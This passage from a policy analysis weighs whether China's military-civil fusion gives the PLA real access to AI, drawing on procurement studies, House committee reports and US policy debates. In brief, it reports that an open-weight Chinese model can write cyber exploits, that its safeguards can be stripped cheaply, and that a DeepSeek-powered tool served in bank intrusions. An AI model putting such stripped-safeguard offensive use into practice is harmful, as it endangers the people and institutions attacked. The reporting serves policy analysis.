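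Even if the counts are right, fusion policy may not be the cause. Seventy-three of the nontraditional vendors date from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was turning fusion into a national priority, which is consistent with the policy having encouraged them. But China's technology sector was growing fast in those years, and a drone company would have seen the army as a customer even without the policy. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy is responsible. Their records begin in 2023, so they cannot compare the army's suppliers before and after the policy.

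### What the PLA asks for

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines what the PLA wants to buy. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in the same two years. Many concern the flow of information from sensors to commanders and weapons. The PLA wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, to find American ships and submarines, to recognise people by their gait, and to produce and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

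The PLA wants software that helps commanders make decisions because it considers its officer corps weak and hopes AI will compensate. Probasco and colleagues add that the defence conglomerates have struggled to develop this technology, so the PLA is looking to commercial companies. They think the requests describe sensitive needs so openly because a company with no military contacts can bid only if it knows what the army wants. Cheung had reached a similar view of the conglomerates.

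Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Armies buy experiments and prototypes this way. This is a sensible way to learn about a new technology, but many prototypes never enter service, and a request is only evidence of what the PLA wants. The PLA published roughly one AI-related award for every three requests, though some awards are missing from the public record and the gap does not mean that the other projects failed. The details are also hard for outsiders to check, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues chose not to cite individual documents.

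### Commercial models on military networks

The PLA can now obtain civilian large language models with hardly any help from fusion. DeepSeek and Alibaba release free "open-weight" models, which users can run on their own machines. The PLA can put such a model on an isolated network without signing a contract with the developer or even notifying it.

In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report that included examples of PLA procurement notices seeking Chinese AI models. The report was mainly about American businesses' use of Chinese models, as the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) shows. Both chairmen want tighter restrictions on those models, but the procurement notices are still useful evidence. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills*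 (2026), the earliest notice dates from October 2024 and called for models from Zhipu, a Beijing developer, on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command information system that would support development work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A notice in May listed four Chinese model families that had to work without internet access, and one in July called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records.

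Another July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed environment in which personnel practise attacking and defending computer systems. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS points out that the notice describes what the military wanted to buy, and that the committees gave no example of the PLA using DeepSeek in a real operation.

None of these notices shows that DeepSeek or Alibaba worked with the army. Airbnb told the same investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, on servers in the United States, and that it has neither paid a Chinese developer nor made a commercial agreement with one. The PLA could do the same, so its use of a company's models is not by itself evidence of military-civil fusion.

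Zhipu may be different. In an annex on the company's links with the PLA's Cyberspace Force, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner reported that people associated with one of the force's bureaus had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau is thought to handle signals intelligence and cyber espionage. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between Zhipu and the force, but did not say what the visitors discussed. A working relationship of this kind would be much closer than a download to what fusion is supposed to achieve, but the public evidence for it is thin.

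Chinese military researchers have also used American models to train Chinese ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed many of them. The researchers widely used distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more powerful one. Researchers at a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing could not put classified material into a foreign system, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. That model could then run entirely inside military networks.

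This work is less sophisticated than it may seem. GPT-3.5 was an old model when the paper appeared in 2025, and the Claude 3 Haiku model that another group used to produce training data was one of Anthropic's smaller ones. Some of the military examples are ordinary engineering. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology, for instance, shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone. But the papers show that PLA researchers can adapt commercial AI themselves and do not depend on Chinese companies to supply it.

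Ding's measure would miss almost all of this, because free downloads don't appear in figures for defence contracts, investment funds or patents. China could therefore remain poor at civil-military integration in general while its army gets good language models almost as soon as Chinese companies release them.

### From access to a working system

A military capability requires much more than a model. To use a model in a command system, the PLA must connect it to reliable data, run it on secure hardware, test it against an enemy who is trying to deceive it, and train officers to know when it is wrong. Most of the public evidence comes from early in this process. For example, AsiaOne reports that the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware, but in simulated maritime operations. The TB-001 is in service, but it is an aircraft, and its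 flights near Taiwan provide little evidence of how good its AI is.

Cyber operations are probably the exception, because turning a capable model into a usable weapon takes much less work. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as a model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committee also cites public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If an attacker can do this with public tools, a specialised PLA unit presumably can too, with or without military-civil fusion.

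Corruption is a serious obstacle for anything that must go through the ordinary procurement system. In July 2023 the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons buying, publicly asked for tips about procurement corruption going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of that time and was by then defence minister. Beijing removed Li in October 2023, and the party expelled him in June 2024 for taking and giving bribes. Li's predecessor at the department, Zhang Youxia, later became the PLA's most senior uniformed officer. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced that Zhang was under investigation for serious violations of discipline and law, without saying whether the case concerned procurement.

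The purge has also reached the suppliers. In December 2023 China's top political advisory body dropped the chairmen of China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and Norinco, two of the three state-owned enterprises that won the most AI contracts in the CSET data. Commanders of the Rocket Force lost their posts the same year, so the number of missiles may be a poor measure of China's missile programme, one of the successes in Cheung's account. Bribery can lead the army to pay for equipment that does not work, and fear of investigation can make honest officials reluctant to risk buying from an unknown company.

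The purge does not seem to have stopped the PLA from buying AI in small amounts. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. Some of that increase may reflect more purchases, and some may reflect officers publishing more of their contracts because investigators are watching.

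## What the framework does to Western assessments of AI risk

Critics of the techno-security picture worry about its effect on American policy. If China is a unitary actor, any advance at a civilian AI company is also a military advance, because the army can have it on request, and every Chinese laboratory is part of a state race. American restraint then looks futile, since Beijing would order its laboratories to carry on regardless. That last conclusion also assumes that Beijing wants to win more than it fears the risks, since a government with full control of its laboratories could instead order them to stop.

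American officials and forecasters have drawn each of these conclusions, at least in part. There is little sign that they got them from Cheung.

### The unitary actor in American policy

Christopher Ford's *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy* (2018) makes a very strong version of the claim about military access. Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, told an audience at Los Alamos that any technology China could get hold of, and that officials thought useful for national security, would reach the military "pretty much no matter what". The speech was about export controls, with civil nuclear trade as its main example, and did not discuss AI. Ford had good evidence that Chinese leaders wanted to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, but went straight from that aim to near-certainty about the result.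 Ford repeated the point in New Paradigms Forum's *Preventing U.S. Industry's Exploitation by China's "Military-Civil Fusion" Strategy*, writing that technology under Chinese jurisdiction "can and will be diverted" if the PLA or the security services want it.

Someone deciding on an export licence can reasonably worry about military use, because a Chinese company would probably break a promise of civilian use if the army insisted. But this does not mean that the army knows what every Chinese AI company is doing, or that it could make use of that work.

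*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, presents AI as a race between states. The commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains. It recommended multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give the project national priority. It described China's work on advanced models as partly government-led and partly "ostensibly private", which implies that private ownership is a front. Yet in its key findings the commission judged that the United States led in AI models and computing power, and it mentioned no Chinese programme like the one it wanted Congress to fund.

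The Pentagon later applied a military label to the companies themselves when it updated its list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list, on 8 June 2026. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts 17 new parent companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree, and 48 subsidiaries of companies already listed. Tencent had been on the list since 2025, so Fortune (2026) observed that the United States had declared that three of China's most prominent AI companies were aiding the Chinese military. The practical effect is smaller than the label suggests. The Pentagon cannot sign contracts with listed companies after 30 June 2026, but Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) expects little immediate impact because of the kinds of companies listed.

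The Pentagon had some grounds for these additions. Baidu reportedly worked with a state arms conglomerate on AI for command and control, and Alibaba's cloud business apparently supported data centres meant to promote fusion. But the law covers both direct and indirect ties to the PLA, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*, so a company's listing is very weak evidence of how much of its AI the PLA has.

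*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, takes centralisation furthest. In it, Beijing begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The best researchers merge into a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and most new chips go to one secure site at a nuclear power station. However, China starts out with separate companies and little government support, and centralises because it is falling behind, so the scenario predicts a unitary state rather than assuming one. So far the prediction looks wrong. Mid-2026 has passed with no public sign of a merger, and DeepSeek spent the summer and autumn raising money from Tencent and other investors.

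Cheung is not to blame for these claims. Ford spoke four years before *Innovate to Dominate* came out and named no scholar. The commission shares Cheung's interest in the atomic bomb programme, but that is a standard episode in the history of Chinese technology, and the commission's term is "techno-nationalism". Cheung thought fusion had produced modest results and said that Western governments exaggerated them. People can easily repeat a phrase like "techno-security state" without such qualifications, but the report that most clearly draws on Cheung's research was an attempt to correct Washington's exaggerations.

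### What Washington got wrong about fusion

In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai objected to four beliefs: that Xi invented fusion, that it gave China a clear military advantage over the United States, that the law forced companies to take part, and that nearly every Chinese company was already doing so.

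Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China had to share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said much the same. The investor Peter Thiel claimed that a change to China's constitution required this sharing. The change was to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members and lists military-civil fusion as one of several strategies. China's legislature had been considering a law on fusion since 2012 but had not passed one, and Chinese experts complained that the lack of a legal basis was holding fusion back.

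The belief that nearly everyone took part was less accurate. In 2019, Chinese experts estimated that 2 per cent of private high-tech companies did defence work, mostly in supporting roles, up from under 1 per cent in 2010. Companies could also resist the state. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated, then handed it over on paper, which made it much harder to use.

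Kania and Laskai accepted that Beijing could force a company to surrender a particular technology, with or without a law, but doubted that force could make thousands of suppliers collaborate on complex weapons. This answers Ford well, because it distinguishes seizing one technology from building a working system. In Defense One's *A Sharper Approach to China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths*, they called American concerns "legitimate" and said that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. They objected to how the United States targeted its response. In May 2020, for example, the Trump administration restricted visas for students and researchers from universities involved in fusion, but defined fusion as acquiring and diverting foreign technology. That definition describes technology theft and transfer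 in general, and misses the domestic reforms central to China's policy.

Ding offers a precedent from the Cold War, when analysts inferred Soviet strength from weak evidence. They took it as a sign of strength that 42 per cent of the Soviet defence industry's output was civilian. This output did not show that civilian technology was improving weapons, and arms plants may have made goods such as refrigerators only because the civilian economy made them badly. Analysts drew similar conclusions from the floor space of Soviet factories, which measures what a country puts into its arms industry but not how well the industry uses it.

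Analysts can make the same mistake with fusion funds. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 of them, with anticipated funding of over $68.5 billion, but officials often announce the sum they hope to raise rather than the money they have. The Soviet case is a useful warning about such indicators, but it is a poor guide to what China can do because the Soviet army had nothing like China's commercial technology sector to draw on.

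### The opposite mistake

An analyst who distrusts the unitary picture can easily become complacent. CSET's procurement study found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions winning AI contracts from the PLA were not under American sanctions. Washington has long tried to slow China's military by cutting a few big arms makers off from technology and funding, which works less well when hundreds of small companies also supply the PLA. Having so many suppliers also makes it harder for an American university or investor to check a Chinese partner.

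The 1260H list now includes the famous AI companies, but the PLA's repeat suppliers are mostly obscure. A fragmented supply base may be inefficient for the PLA and still be harder for the United States to restrict than an efficient one with ten large companies.

Kania sounded more worried two years after the report on myths. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, her testimony to the commission that later proposed the Manhattan Project, Kania (2023) still called fusion incomplete and doubted that it would ever be seamless, but also called it a "critical enabler" of China's rise as a military power. American defence circles had often assumed that the PLA was unlikely to be truly innovative, but it had kept exceeding expectations. Kania saw more progress in emerging industries than in traditional arms. If she is right, a national average such as Ding's, which puts China far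 behind the United States, could understate how well fusion works for AI.

Partial success could be enough, because the PLA does not need most of China's technology companies. In a war over Taiwan it might need a few good systems for finding ships, coordinating drones and breaking into networks, and 2 per cent of a very large industry is still many potential suppliers.

### Whether China is racing towards AGI

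The case for an American crash programme is stronger if Beijing has one too. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson (2025) argues that AGI has become a top priority for the party. The Beijing city government and the science ministry have backed an institute for general AI since 2020. In 2023 the city published measures that called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025 Shanghai set up a programme covering fields such as brain-inspired intelligence. That month Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

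Others think China mainly wants to put existing AI to use. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times in August 2025 that China was far less concerned than Silicon Valley with surpassing human intelligence. The adoption targets in the AI Plus campaign support their argument. Johnson answers that Beijing sees no need to choose, because adoption brings growth and political legitimacy while frontier research gives China control of the technology.

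Johnson is right that the adoption targets do not rule out an interest in AGI, and shows convincingly that some Chinese institutions are pursuing it. The evidence about the top leadership is much weaker. Johnson acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term, describes the 2025 Politburo session as a "tacit endorsement", and says that the AI Plus policy "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and some local schemes look like ordinary industrial policy. Anhui's "general AI" competition attracted more than 300 teams and offered provincial subsidies to some winning projects that located there. Zeng found much the same competition for business after the 2017 plan.

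Wu's remark raises a different problem for both sides, because Alibaba could race towards superintelligence for commercial reasons, without any order from Beijing. Americans who fear losing to a Chinese state project may then be worrying about the wrong thing, but those who fear unsafe AI have little reason to worry less. Companies competing for customers could cut corners on safety just as a government programme could, and perhaps no single official could slow them all down.

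### Whether American controls create what they assume

Bartley argues that American export bans led Chinese planners to treat chips and computing even more as matters of national security. If so, the controls helped to create the centralised China that Washington had cited to justify them. Kania similarly predicted in 2023 that military-civil fusion would become more urgent for Beijing as competition intensified and American policies came to look like containment.

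The timing supports a modest version of this claim, in which American pressure probably sped up a drive for self-reliance that was already under way. China adopted a national plan to develop its own technology in 2006, and in 2015 the Made in China 2025 programme set a 40 per cent target for domestic mobile phone chips. Both came before the American sanctions on ZTE in 2018. The two policy documents that Bartley cites as signs of tighter coordination date from July 2021 and the summer of 2022. The sweeping American controls on advanced chips followed in October 2022, so they cannot have caused either document, though earlier sanctions may have. Bartley also attributes the change to local governments' failure to deliver what Beijing wanted.

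Restrictions may also change what companies want. When Kania and Laskai wrote, China barred companies with foreign investors from the licences they needed to participate fully in fusion, and companies with customers abroad had reason to avoid a military reputation. The security company Qihoo 360 left the New York Stock Exchange and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty. If the United States cuts off investment and markets for Chinese technology companies generally, it removes some of what kept them out of military work. Kania and Laskai therefore wanted to give companies that stayed out of such work easier access to the American market.

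Tencent is trying to get off the Pentagon's list, so at least one large company still cares about its reputation in the United States. But rewarding good behaviour is harder with AI than with most products, because the PLA can download an open-weight model whether or not its developer approves. US officials would have to decide whether to hold that against the developer.

None of this proves that the chip controls were a mistake. A supporter could accept that they pushed China towards central control and still think they were worthwhile if they left Chinese developers with fewer advanced chips.

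### Negotiating with a unified Beijing

At their summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would cooperate on AI "guardrails". Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Lawfare, 2026) that Beijing will bring "a more unified state position" to any talks, while American negotiators will face the pressures of an open debate. Wang points out that China has no independent unions, digital rights groups or parents' organisations to challenge AI policy. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised big-data surveillance and a planned national cyber identity system, the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account.

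This is good evidence that the Chinese public cannot organise against AI, but the fragmented model describes bargaining inside the state, which censorship does not prevent. Baidu, for example, lobbied quietly over the 2023 rules on generative AI. Beijing could therefore present a unified position in negotiations and still have trouble getting provinces and companies to carry out its promises. Wang also warns that for Beijing "AI safety" includes ideological control and regime security, so a unified position may concern different dangers from the ones Americans want to discuss.

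The table sets out what the United States stands to gain or lose from each assumption about China.

| | China is in fact coordinated | China is in fact fragmented |
|---|---|---|
| The US assumes coordination | Export controls: broad limits block real routes to the PLA. Racing: the US prepares for a real national programme. Verification: Beijing can enforce a deal, and inspectors watch for organised cheating. | Export controls: broad limits hurt civilian companies and push them towards the state. Racing: the US takes safety risks to beat a national programme that does not exist. Verification: the US trusts Beijing to enforce a deal that companies quietly ignore, or mistakes their breaches for state deception. |
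| The US assumes fragmentation | Export controls: narrow limits miss technology that civilian buyers pass to the PLA. Racing: a concentrated programme takes the US by surprise. Verification: inspectors mistake organised cheating for local disobedience. | Export controls: limits focus on known military users, though small suppliers are hard to track. Racing: the US watches several competing companies. Verification: inspectors check companies and data centres separately. |

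One of these mistakes is easier to correct than the other. If Washington sets export controls too narrowly, it can tighten them, although it cannot recover technology that has already left. If it starts a crash programme against a rival that does not exist, Beijing may respond with a programme of its own, which American officials would then take as confirmation of their original assumption.

If China really could direct every laboratory, it would be a dangerous competitor, but it could also keep a promise on their behalf, an implication that supporters of the unitary picture seldom draw. A fragmented China would be less threatening but also less able to keep its promises. Inspectors who relied on a Chinese regulator for company records to verify those promises might end up with the equivalent of Didi's printouts. They would do better to inspect the data centres directly, where they could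 count chips without first working out who gives the orders, but Beijing would have to let them in.
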